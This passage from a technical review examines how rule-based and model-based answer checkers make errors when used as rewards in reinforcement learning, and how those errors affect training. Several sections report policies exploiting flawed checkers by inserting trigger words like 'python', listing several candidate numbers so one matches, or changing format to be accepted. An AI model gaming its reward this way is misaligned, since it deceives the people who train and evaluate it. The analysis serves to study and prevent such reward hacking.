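The last row of the table comes from a question about two workers who can each finish a job alone, one in 12 days and the other in 14. Together they need 84/13 days, or about 6.4615, so the response is more accurate than the reference answer. The two values differ by about 0.024%, so a checker with a 1% tolerance would accept the response, but one with a 0.01% tolerance, like the cascade in Xin's audit, would reject it.

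A wrong reference answer does more damage, because the checker then rejects correct responses and accepts any response that repeats the error. Recall figures like those of Huang and colleagues don't count these errors, because GPT-4o labeled responses by whether they agreed with the reference answer.

There is little good evidence on how often rules reject correct answers in mathematics datasets. Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong reference answers, but they weren't looking for them, so we can infer almost nothing about the rate. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a study in which 16.4% of the model answers marked wrong were correct. Some failed because the reference answer was incomplete and others because the equivalence check didn't work, but the survey doesn't separate the two. It also puts the share of faulty reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, at 11%.

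### Repairs

The easiest fix is better normalisation. The DeepSeek-Math normaliser rejected only 4.4% of Xin's whitespace and punctuation rewrites, compared with 37.2% for Math-Verify's default mode. A developer could probably remove most of Math-Verify's failures on these rewrites by trimming the answer before passing it in. But the DeepSeek-Math normaliser can't do algebra, and it rejected 35% of the rewritten square roots and 25% of the rewrites in the fractions and decimals category. Xu and colleagues list 31 subtypes of mismatch, so developers who rely on text rules alone will have to keep adding rules.

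Symbolic libraries handle much of the algebra. Math-Verify's default mode rejected 0.2% of the rewritten square roots. It rejects correct answers more often when they have an unusual structure. Tao and colleagues tested checkers on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to verify. The Math-Verify library had a recall of 38.6%, partly because it failed to match lists with sets, while a module in verl with nearly the same name had 68.4%. An older verl checker had 10.1%. These figures are much lower than in ordinary use because every question in the set had already caused Prime Verifier to reject at least one correct answer. A symbolic library also cannot detect that "odd" answers the question, or that the reference answer is wrong.

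The third option is to add a small language model that rechecks the answers the rule rejects. Xu and colleagues built one, TinyV, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong ones. Some examples came from the audit, and others were artificial variants that a larger model wrote and the reviewing models then labelled. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the boxed answer, and outputs "True" or "False". It runs only when Prime Verifier has rejected a response, and a "True" changes the reward from 0 to 1.

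TinyV added only about 6% to the time per training step, because the rule had already accepted most of the correct responses. Policies trained with it ended up somewhat better on average. A version that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

Cai and colleagues use the same model, TinyV, to estimate how often the rule is wrong during training. They have it recheck a random sample of the rule's rejections and scale up the result. If TinyV rechecks 10% of the rejections and overturns 30, the rule has made about 300 false negatives. If the rule accepted 2,700 responses, its recall is then about 90%. Any errors in TinyV's verdicts will affect the estimate.

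A rechecker can also introduce false positives, which rules mostly avoid. In the audit, about 139,000 rejections were not confirmed false negatives. If a rechecker wrongly accepted 5% of those, it would reward about 7,000 wrong answers while recovering up to 87,000 correct ones. That would probably be worthwhile if the errors were random, but a policy might learn to produce the kind of answer the rechecker wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. TinyV also relies on Prime Verifier to extract the answer, so it can't recover a correct response whose answer isn't boxed. It judges every answer against the recorded one, even when the recorded one is wrong.

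## What does a wrong reward do to training?

Random errors in the reward mostly slow training down. Some policies still learn well when researchers flip 30% or 40% of the verdicts. Errors that depend on how a response is written are more dangerous, because the policy can learn to trigger them, and even a rare one can ruin a training run. This distinction matters for rule checkers, which always give the same text the same verdict. It also matters for the most striking evidence against rule rewards, a test by Su and colleagues in which a policy got worse as it trained on more exam questions.

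### One group of eight responses

The ExamQA question on the *Tao Te Ching* has the reference answer "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". If the policy writes 8 responses and 5 are right but worded differently, such as "Laozi thinks we can gain knowledge without practice", a rule that compares texts rejects all 8. Every advantage is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

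If only one of the 5 correct responses matches the reference answer's wording, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, as in the earlier example with one pass in eight. The other seven each get about −0.38, even though four of them are correct. A perfect checker would give each correct response +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The advantages of the 5 correct responses add up to +1.13, compared with +3.87 under the perfect checker. So the update still favours correct answers on balance, but only weakly, and it mostly teaches the policy one particular wording.

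False negatives also make empty groups more common. If the policy gets a question right 20% of the time, all 8 responses are wrong in about 17% of groups ($0.8^8$). Math-Verify rejected 53% of correct responses to general science questions in Huang and colleagues' test. At that rate, only 9.4% of responses would pass, and about 45% of groups would contain no pass ($0.906^8$). This calculation treats the rejections as independent. In practice they cluster on certain questions, so some questions would almost never produce a useful group.

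### How random errors scale the signal

Let $a$ be the false positive rate (the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts) and $b$ the false negative rate (1 minus recall). A correct response then earns $1 - b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. The gap between them is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b.$$

With a perfect checker, the gap is 1. If $r^*$ is the reward that a response deserves (0 or 1) and $\tilde{r}$ is the reward it gets, the same result reads

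$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = a + J r^*.$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant $a$ and leaves the correct signal multiplied by $J$. Gupta and Joshi point out that $J$ is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. A rule with no false positives and 93% recall has a $J$ of 0.93. On general science, Math-Verify's $J$ was about 0.47.

The sign of $J$ determines the direction of learning:

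- If $J$ is above zero, correct responses earn more on average, so the policy improves, but more slowly than with a perfect checker.
- If $J$ is zero, correct and wrong responses earn the same. A coin toss has this effect, and so does a checker that rejects everything. The policy drifts or stays where it is.
- If $J$ is below zero, wrong responses earn more, and the policy learns to give them.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly makes up for a small $J$. In the science example, with 20% of responses correct, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.40 under a perfect checker and 0.29 under Math-Verify. In a large group, the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses falls from $1/0.40 = 2.5$ under the perfect checker to $0.47/0.29 \approx 1.6$ under Math-Verify. The gap under Math-Verify is thus 64% of the gap under a perfect checker, compared with 47%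 without the division.

All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Under this assumption, Cai and colleagues prove that errors leave the direction of the average update unchanged. Subtracting the group mean only scales the update by $1 - 1/K$, or 7/8 for a group of $K = 8$. If errors also depend on wording or format, the average update has an extra term, equal to the covariance between the checker's errors and the direction in which each response pushes the policy. For example, a checker that rejects correct answers written as decimals but accepts them as fractions trains the policy to write fractions. That is harmless, but a checker that accepts wrong answers containing a certain word trains the policy to use that word.

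$J$ is also an average over questions. A rule's rejections cluster on certain questions, so a $J$ of 0.9 may mean that the policy learns at full speed from nine questions in ten and learns nothing from the tenth.

### Experiments with random flips

Models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs. They chose code because unit tests (small checks of a program's output) can show almost without error whether a program is correct, which let them add errors at a known rate. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems with three tests each.

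In the main experiment, each problem had probability $p$ of having every test result inverted for all its responses, which makes $J = 1 - 2p$. Without noise, the open model Qwen3 8B scored 0.890, which is roughly the average share of tests passed. It ended within 1 percentage point of that score at flip rates of 5% to 20%, lost 2 points at 30%, and did much worse at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain; at a flip rate of 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

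Flipping the results of individual responses lowered scores more than flipping whole groups, even though $J$ was the same. At a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 with individual flips and to 0.891 with group flips. The best score of GLM4 9B, another open model, fell from 0.905 to 0.866 with individual flips and to 0.900 with group flips. Each result for individual flips comes from only one or two runs.

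Plesner and colleagues attribute the difference to how errors correlate within a group and how GRPO normalises rewards. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average update is $(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A$, which still points the right way when $p$ is below one half. If all 8 responses are wrong, inverting the group makes all 8 pass, and the advantages stay at zero. But if each response has an independent 10% chance of flipping, at least one flips in 57% of such groups. When exactly one flips, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Over many questions the effects of these flips roughly cancel, but they make each update noisier.

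This experiment is probably too optimistic a guide to rule checkers. A rule that rejects unusual wordings doesn't invert whole groups, and it repeats its mistakes. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a correct answer that failed once would usually pass later.

Other experiments show that tolerance of wrong rewards depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, it didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links this tolerance to how well a model can do the task before training.

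Gupta and Joshi also report results from Rad and colleagues, who varied the two error rates separately on coding tasks. The policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did. One likely reason is that wrong responses outnumber correct ones on hard questions, so a given false positive rate produces more errors than the same false negative rate.

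A delay can also become a permanent loss if training stops after a fixed number of steps, because a policy that learns more slowly ends with lower accuracy. Wrong rewards also strengthen the effect of the penalty for drifting from the original model, since maximising $J$ times accuracy minus $\beta$ times the drift is the same as maximising accuracy minus $\beta/J$ times the drift. At a $J$ of 0.47, the penalty is in effect about twice as strong, and more training won't change that. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues with a fixed budget, a drift penalty and no clip on large updates, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Restoring the clip recovered about 6 points in a short test.

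### Wrong reference answers and misleading benchmarks

A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, unlike a random flip of the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as reference answers. On such a question the checker rejects every correct response, so $b = 1$ and $J = -a$, which is negative whenever the policy repeats the recorded mistake.

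Accuracy fell steadily, by up to 11.4%, as the share of wrong reference answers grew. It fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of them were wrong, according to Gupta and Joshi. When all the reference answers were wrong, the trained model did about as well as the untrained model on MATH-500 with one attempt per question, but was less likely to get at least one answer right in several attempts. Rewarding the format alone worked better than training on only wrong reference answers.

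Some models improve on mathematics benchmarks under almost any reward, which may help explain why a policy trained entirely on wrong answers can match its starting point. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Researchers disagree about why Qwen models tolerate wrong rewards. The training algorithm may strengthen useful habits that the model already has, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. I would therefore put less weight on noise tolerance measured with Qwen models on MATH-500, including the 72.0% result from Lv and colleagues.

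### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi call an error *systematic* when it depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword or a format. They take the distinction from Egashira and colleagues, who built faulty checkers for simple arithmetic tasks. One checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy trained on it ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the trigger was the opening word "Certainly". The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

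A trigger can do this even if it is rare at first. Suppose that 1% of wrong responses contain it and the checker makes no other errors, so $J$ is 0.99. On a hard question, the response with the trigger may be the only one of 8 to pass, which earns it +2.65. The update makes the trigger more likely, so more wrong responses contain it and the false positive rate rises. Once nearly every response contains it, nearly all of them pass, and the reward no longer depends on correctness. $J$ described the checker accurately at the start of training, but the policy's responses then changed.

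When a perfect checker was used every 10 steps, training that would have stalled was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using the checker every 2 steps.

Systematic false negatives tend to do less harm, because the policy can often learn to avoid them. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. In another study, policies learned to add a box to their answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. The policy can only adapt this way if the checker accepts some form of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues found that progress stalled when false negatives covered a whole domain.

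### Repairing real false negatives

False negatives from real rule checkers seem to lower scores by a few points. Gupta and Joshi report that in Xu and colleagues' experiments, policies averaged 51.82 with the rule alone and 54.46 when TinyV rechecked the answers the rule rejected. The rule also slowed learning early on.

Cai and colleagues had less success with a similar fix. They trained four small models on mathematics with a rule checker, then again with TinyV rechecking the responses the rule checker rejected. The recheck lowered average accuracy for three of the four, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. They don't explain why their result differs from Xu and colleagues', but TinyV's false positives may have outweighed the correct answers it recovered.

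They propose leaving the verdicts unchanged and adjusting the update for known error rates. They describe two corrections, which are easiest to follow with their test values of $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, so $J = 0.7$.

The backward correction replaces each reward with $(\tilde{r} - a)/J$. A pass becomes $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$ and a fail becomes $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$, while a wrong response averages 0. The corrected rewards are right on average, but dividing by a small $J$ makes them very noisy.

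The forward correction needs only $b$. It multiplies the push from each accepted response by $b = 0.2$ and the push from each rejected one by $b - 1 = -0.8$. These multipliers average zero for correct responses ($0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8$) and $-0.7$ for wrong ones ($0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8$). The update therefore improves the policy by making wrong responses less likely.

GRPO usually normalises rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which cancels both corrections because they only shift or rescale a reward with two possible values. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the correction itself. The forward weight is the original reward minus a constant, and in theory subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. Cai and colleagues suggest the subtraction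 matters in practice because batches are small and large updates are clipped.

With a real rule checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule and used TinyV only to estimate $b$. The gain was much larger in an artificial test where the checker's errors depended on format. That checker rejected 5% of correct responses in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, and accepted 20% of wrong responses. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards, and 31.9% after training with the forward correction.

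$J$ was 0.75 for safe formats and 0.35 for risky ones, so the simple theory predicts learning in both cases. The uncorrected policy nevertheless ended below its starting point, so a positive $J$ does not guarantee improvement. The test changed several things at once, and the false positives may have done as much damage as the dependence on format.

### Accuracy falls as training data grows

In the first version of their preprint, *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared rewards from a rule with rewards from a model verifier on up to 100,000 training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, sampling four responses per question and giving each a reward of 0 or 1. Their training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same question, so, as in GRPO, a question gives no signal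 if every response gets 0.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The first row is the untrained model.

| Training questions | ExamQA, rule | ExamQA, model verifier | School mathematics, rule | School mathematics, model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 20,000 | 26.2 | 30.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| 60,000 | 20.1 | 33.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
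| 80,000 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| 100,000 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 65.0 |

On ExamQA, the policy trained with the rule lost almost everything it had gained. On school mathematics, it nearly caught up with the other policy by 60,000 questions but lost 9.7 points between 80,000 and 100,000. The conference version includes only the ExamQA results.

The fall is too large to be sampling error, since the ExamQA test has 6,000 questions. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because Su and colleagues don't report repeated runs. In their main experiment, the same algorithm and model verifier reached 28.1% on ExamQA with 30,000 training questions, compared with about 31.6% estimated from the table. So results may vary by a few points between runs, but that wouldn't easily explain a steady fall of 9.3 points.

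They also tried replacing the rule's pass or fail with Jaccard similarity, a measure of word overlap that divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words in both together. This did worse than the pass-or-fail rule with all three training algorithms. On school mathematics, the overlap reward led to accuracies of 41.7%, 46.2% and 44.6%, compared with 57.2%, 56.5% and 58.5% for the rule. The 41.7% is below the untrained model's 43.4%.

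The *Tao Te Ching* question shows why. The response "affirms the decisive role of practice in understanding" means the opposite of the reference answer but shares 7 of 9 different words with it, so it gets a reward of 0.78. The correct response "he thinks knowledge doesn't need practice" shares 1 of 13 and gets 0.08. Su and colleagues suggest that extra words in the responses and reference answers lowered the rewards for correct answers. Overlap also gives high rewards to wrong answers that reuse the right words, while a strict text match would reject these answers.

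### What could explain the fall?

Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the limits of rules on free-form answers, but they don't investigate how it happened. It is also unclear which rule they used. In the first version of the paper, they describe a rule that passes any response containing the reference answer, but in the conference version they describe an exact match on the final answer. Both versions report the same ExamQA results to the decimal, so one description is probably wrong or imprecise.

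Random error with a constant $J$ doesn't fit the results. If $J were positive, more training should have helped or at least done no harm. If it were negative, the policy shouldn't have initially improved from 15.0% to 26.2%. False negatives could have left so little signal that the drift penalty pulled the policy back towards the untrained model. But as the policy moved back, the rule would have begun to provide a useful signal again, so accuracy should have levelled off well above the starting point.

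Noisy updates are harder to rule out. If 5% of responses pass, all four responses to a question fail 81% of the time, and most of the learning comes from a few lucky matches. Over a long run, such updates might damage the policy even if they point in the right direction on average. Still, the same sparse signal produced a large gain over the first 20,000 questions.

A systematic cause therefore seems more likely. The policy may have learned to exploit the containment rule. If the reference answer is "12", a final line reading "10, 11, 12 or 13" passes because it contains "12". The model that graded the test received only the final line and had instructions to reject unclear answers, so it would probably have marked this wrong. An exploit that the policy found late in training would also fit the sudden drop in mathematics. However, this trick wouldn't work under exact matching.

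Alternatively, the policy may have learned to imitate the short wording of the reference answers and stopped reasoning, which could happen under either rule. But Su and colleagues trained a model directly on the reference answers, without any reasoning, and it scored 23.1% on ExamQA, so imitation alone doesn't seem enough to bring accuracy down to 16.9%.

Between 20,000 and 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 27.3% to 17.8% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and from 31.4% to 20.5% in the humanities. These losses are too similar for the main cause to be that the policy specialised in questions with numerical answers, where the rule works best. If it were, science and engineering should have held up better than the humanities.

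The policy trained with the model verifier kept improving under the same algorithm, so the algorithm alone can't be the cause. More questions also meant more training steps, so the test can't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. The share of answers the rule accepted during training would help narrow down the cause. If it kept rising while test accuracy fell, the policy was probably exploiting the rule, and if both fell, unstable training would be more likely. Su and colleagues report neither this share nor any responses from late in training.

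## Can a language model check answers against a reference?

A large language model can check short answers against a reference. It agrees with human markers on about 93% of short exam answers, including many worded in ways that a rule can't match. Policies trained on a good model verifier's judgements tend to score higher than policies trained with a rule. However, model verifiers accept more wrong answers than rules do, and a policy can learn to write text that they wrongly accept. The best-known results may also overstate the benefit, because the verifier's own teacher model almost certainly marked the test.

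### What the verifier reads

Su and colleagues' verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the last non-empty line of the policy's response, where the policy is instructed to put its conclusion. The verifier doesn't receive the working, which keeps the input short and prevents a long, confident argument from influencing the verdict. But a correct response can fail if the policy adds a remark after the answer.

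For the *Tao Te Ching* question, the verifier would compare "Laozi thinks we can gain knowledge without practice" with the reference answer "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". The two share almost no words for a rule to match, but a language model can detect that they agree. It also has the question, so it can identify a one-word answer like "odd" as complete.

The verifier is instructed to accept only an exact match, to reject anything unclear or incomplete, and to ignore whether the reference answer is in Chinese or English. The printed instructions use "YES" and "NO" where the paper's formulas use 1 and 0, but the method is the same.

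### From a verdict to a soft reward

The simplest reward is the verdict itself. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and the policy gets that number. But a language model first assigns a probability to every possible next token and then samples one, so a single verdict hides how close the decision was. Su and colleagues' soft reward uses the probabilities directly:

$$r = \frac{P(1)}{P(0) + P(1)}$$

Suppose the verifier gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "0" a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The soft reward is $0.72/0.90 = 0.8$. If the reward were instead sampled from the two verdicts, the same response would get 1 about 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. Both rewards have the same average, but the soft one doesn't vary with which verdict is sampled.

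The preprint has a different formula, probably by mistake. There, Su and colleagues sample a verdict first and set the reward to $P(1)$ if the verdict is 1 and to $1 - P(0)$ if it is 0. In the example, the response would get 0.72 if the verifier judged it correct and 0.82 if the verifier judged it wrong. The newer formula removes this difference, which equals the total probability of all the other tokens and is therefore tiny for a verifier that almost always answers 0 or 1.

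With soft rewards, GRPO can also learn from questions where every response fails, because the rewards nearly always differ a little. If seven responses get 0.01 and one gets 0.05, the mean is 0.015, the standard deviation is about 0.013, and the best response gets an advantage of +2.65. A single correct response in a group of eight gets the same advantage under a binary reward, although here the verifier assigned the answer only a 5% probability of being correct. This large advantage is useful if the small difference in reward reflects a better answer, but it amplifies noise if the difference reflects the verifier's bias toward certain wording. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same response would get an advantage of only 0.04.

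Most soft rewards are close to 0 or 1. Su and colleagues counted 3,000 of them from mathematics training:

- 2,215 were below 0.1.
- 266 were between 0.1 and 0.9.
- 519 were 0.9 or higher.

The middle group is 8.9% of the total. The authors give 9.8%, which looks like two swapped digits.

They also write that soft rewards consistently beat binary ones, by 2.2 to 5.0 points. Their results on ExamQA show gains of 1.5 to 5.3 points across six comparisons (three training algorithms, each with two verifiers). On school mathematics, soft rewards did slightly worse in five of the six comparisons and gained 0.8 points in the other. So soft rewards seem to help on ExamQA but not on mathematics, perhaps because the verifier rarely gives a mathematical answer an intermediate score. The paper doesn't give the distribution of soft rewards on ExamQA, which would help to test this.

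### Training a small verifier

A verifier with 72 billion parameters is slow and expensive to run on every response. Su and colleagues therefore trained one with 7 billion parameters to imitate it:

1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLOO on 40,000 questions, sampling four responses to each, and kept all 160,000 responses.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each response matched the reference answer.
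3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict those judgements.

No person labelled any of the training data. The policy was improving while it produced the responses, so they vary in quality and layout. The authors expect this variation to make the verifier more robust. According to the preprint, half of the 40,000 questions came from ExamQA and half from school mathematics, but according to the conference version, all of them came from ExamQA. The conference version has to be right for the school mathematics results to show that the verifier works on a subject it wasn't trained on.

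The table shows percent accuracy on ExamQA after training Qwen2.5-7B with each kind of reward. Before training, the model scored 15.0%. REINFORCE is the simplest of the three algorithms and weights each response by its reward.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 72B verifier, binary | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| 72B verifier, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
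| Trained 7B verifier, binary | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Untrained 7B verifier | 10.9 | 0.3 | 27.1 |

Su and colleagues emphasise the 7.0-point gain under REINFORCE, from 24.2% to 31.2%. Replacing the rule with a model verifier accounts for 3.1 points, and switching from binary to soft rewards for the other 3.9. The total gain was 3.7 points under RLOO and 7.7 under GRPO. The trained verifier did slightly better than its teacher under REINFORCE and clearly better under GRPO, but each result seems to come from a single run, so I wouldn't read much into the smaller gap.

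The strangest result is in the last row, where the verifier was an untrained 7B model. The policy ended below its starting point under two algorithms, but under GRPO it did as well as with the 72B verifier. Su and colleagues suggest that small models are underconfident and give correct answers probabilities that are too low. That fits the GRPO result, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If correct responses get 0.10 and wrong ones 0.01, rescaling makes the gap as large as if the rewards had been 1 and 0.

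However, underconfidence doesn't explain a score of 0.3%, because a weak reward should leave the policy near 15%, where it started. Something must have pushed the policy away from correct answers, plausibly because the small model wrongly preferred some other kind of response. The paper doesn't include any responses from these runs.

### Smaller gains elsewhere

The policies trained on ExamQA also took tests from outside the dataset. Su and colleagues report these results for RLOO only:

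| Reward | Mathematics (average of five benchmarks) | General reasoning (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 38.9 | 26.8 |
| Rule | 49.6 | 31.7 |
| Trained 7B verifier, soft | 50.6 | 34.0 |

Training with the verifier beats training with the rule by 1.0 points on mathematics and 2.3 on general reasoning. Reinforcement learning with any reasonable reward would produce most of the improvement over the untrained policy. The verifier's advantage shrinks outside ExamQA, but by less than it first appears, because the fair comparison is with its 3.7-point gain on ExamQA under RLOO rather than the 7.0 points under REINFORCE.

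The trained 7B verifier also did badly with a different policy. When Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B with rewards from the rule, it scored 49.3% on school mathematics, and it scored about the same with the 72B verifier. With the trained 7B verifier, it scored 40.6% using soft rewards and 23.1% using binary ones. They describe the trends as consistent across Qwen and DeepSeek models, but these numbers don't support that. The 7B verifier had learned from a Qwen model's responses, and DeepSeek-Math may lay out its answers differently.

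Su and colleagues also stress that their 7B policy beats Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 22.6% on ExamQA. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because practice with this dataset's style of answer helps a lot. Fine-tuning the 7B model directly on the reference answers, without any reasoning, already gave 23.1%.

### Who marked the test?

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct almost certainly marked the ExamQA test as well. Su and colleagues never say so directly, but they introduce the model as their evaluation method, with the majority of $m$ judgements deciding the verdict. They then state that they use $m = 1$ in all later evaluations, which only makes sense if the model did the marking.

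The same model was therefore used both to train the 7B verifier and to grade the policy on the test. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, the 7B verifier probably learned to accept it too, so the policy was rewarded for such answers in training and the test counted them as correct. The policy trained with the rule was graded by the same model but had no chance to learn that model's mistakes. This difference could explain some of the 7.0 points.

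It's hard to say how much, if at all, the ExamQA result is inflated. The examiner's marks differ from people's on about 7% of answers, so its errors could inflate the result by several points, although many of them would affect both policies equally. The gains on outside benchmarks are smaller, which could mean that the ExamQA result is inflated or that the policy learned things specific to ExamQA. People could settle this by marking a few hundred answers from both policies without knowing which policy wrote them.

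### Agreement with people

Su and colleagues compared their examiner with human markers on 500 test answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o. The 72B model agreed with people on 92.9% of the answers. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most answers are wrong and both markers reject most of them.

| Field | Answers | Kappa, 72B model | Kappa, GPT-4o |
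|---|---|---|---|
| Applied sciences | 98 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Unclassified | 89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Social sciences | 129 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 163 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Humanities | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, which include medicine and pharmacy, perhaps because medical terms that look alike can mean different things, and the same thing can have different names. The humanities figure is based on only 21 answers and could easily be due to chance.

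The paper reports how often the 72B model and GPT-4o agree with people, but not how often the 7B verifier that produced the rewards does. It also doesn't separate wrong answers accepted from correct answers rejected, which have different effects on training. Finally, it doesn't identify the model that wrote the 500 responses. This matters because a policy that has trained against a verifier for thousands of steps may write answers that are much harder to judge than those of an ordinary model.

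Su and colleagues also limit their claim to short references, of about four words for the college questions and 30 to 50 words for school mathematics, but they trained on longer ones too. Their verifier beat the rule by 7.6 to 16.2 points on NaturalReasoning and WebInstruct, two datasets whose answers often run to a paragraph. These gains are larger than the gain on ExamQA under each of the three algorithms, with the same number of training questions, but nobody had checked the examiner's judgments against people's for answers this long.

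One NaturalReasoning question asks for a proof of a binomial coefficient identity, and its reference answer is just the identity. A verifier that checks only the last line would have to accept any response that ends by restating the identity, even without a valid proof.

### Other trained verifiers

In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 verifiers with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each verifier reads the whole response, finds the final answer and outputs a single verdict. The training set was built from 19 language models' responses to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each training example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics questions and the examples where the two labels differed. The researchers also added variants, such as equivalent formulas and relabelled options, to teach the verifiers to ignore differences in format.

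On responses to seven datasets that the verifiers had not trained on, the share of correct verdicts was as follows:

| Checker | Mathematics | Short answers | All question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Math-Verify* | 87.7% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 91.9% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| xVerify, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% | 97.4% | 96.7% |

The main advantage of model verifiers is that they can check more kinds of answers. They are a few points better than the rule on mathematics, but on short answers in words the rule performs close to chance. A very small model is enough for most of this checking. GPT-4o would also be affordable for a small project. Chen and colleagues paid \$13.09 to judge 6,122 responses with it, and at that rate 80,000 verdicts would cost about \$170.

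A harder test gives less comfortable results. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, collected 3,989 university and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B answered them, at an average length of over 4,500 tokens, and subject experts labelled the responses. About 45% were correct. (Another benchmark, from a different team, is also called VerifyBench. It also tests whether a verifier can judge one response against a reference answer, but it takes its questions from existing open datasets and uses several models' responses, so scores on the two aren't comparable.)

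Li and colleagues' test includes xVerify and general-verifier, a model with 1.5 billion parameters from a project called General-Reasoner, which reasons in writing before each verdict. They report accuracy and recall. Since we know the share of correct responses, we can estimate the false positive rate $a$ from

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.45 \times \text{recall} + 0.55 \times (1 - a).$$

The figures below are for verifiers that read the whole response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

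| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 89.4% | 85.4% | 7% |
| general-verifier | 79.0% | 93.0% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, with no training as a verifier | 91.1% | 93.7% | 11% |

Of the two trained verifiers, xVerify rejects more correct answers, while general-verifier accepts about a third of the wrong ones. Qwen3-14B, which has no special training, does better overall than either, but it is much larger and therefore slower. When Li and colleagues limited the output to 8 tokens, general-verifier and the Qwen3 models gave no valid verdicts because they reached the limit while still reasoning.

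Mathematics was the hardest subject for xVerify, with the 3-billion-parameter version reaching a recall of 56.9%, compared with 96.2% in chemistry. A verifier that handles chemical names well can still fail to match two long formulas that are equal, even when a symbolic library might match them easily.

General-verifier scored far better in a test by Huang and colleagues, with precision of at least 98% and recall of at least 95% on four ordinary mathematics datasets. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Huang and colleagues used easier questions and gave it only the extracted answer, whereas Li and colleagues gave it the full response and a prompt designed for xVerify. Precision is also higher when most responses are correct, because there are fewer wrong ones to accept. A verifier's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what type of response it judged.

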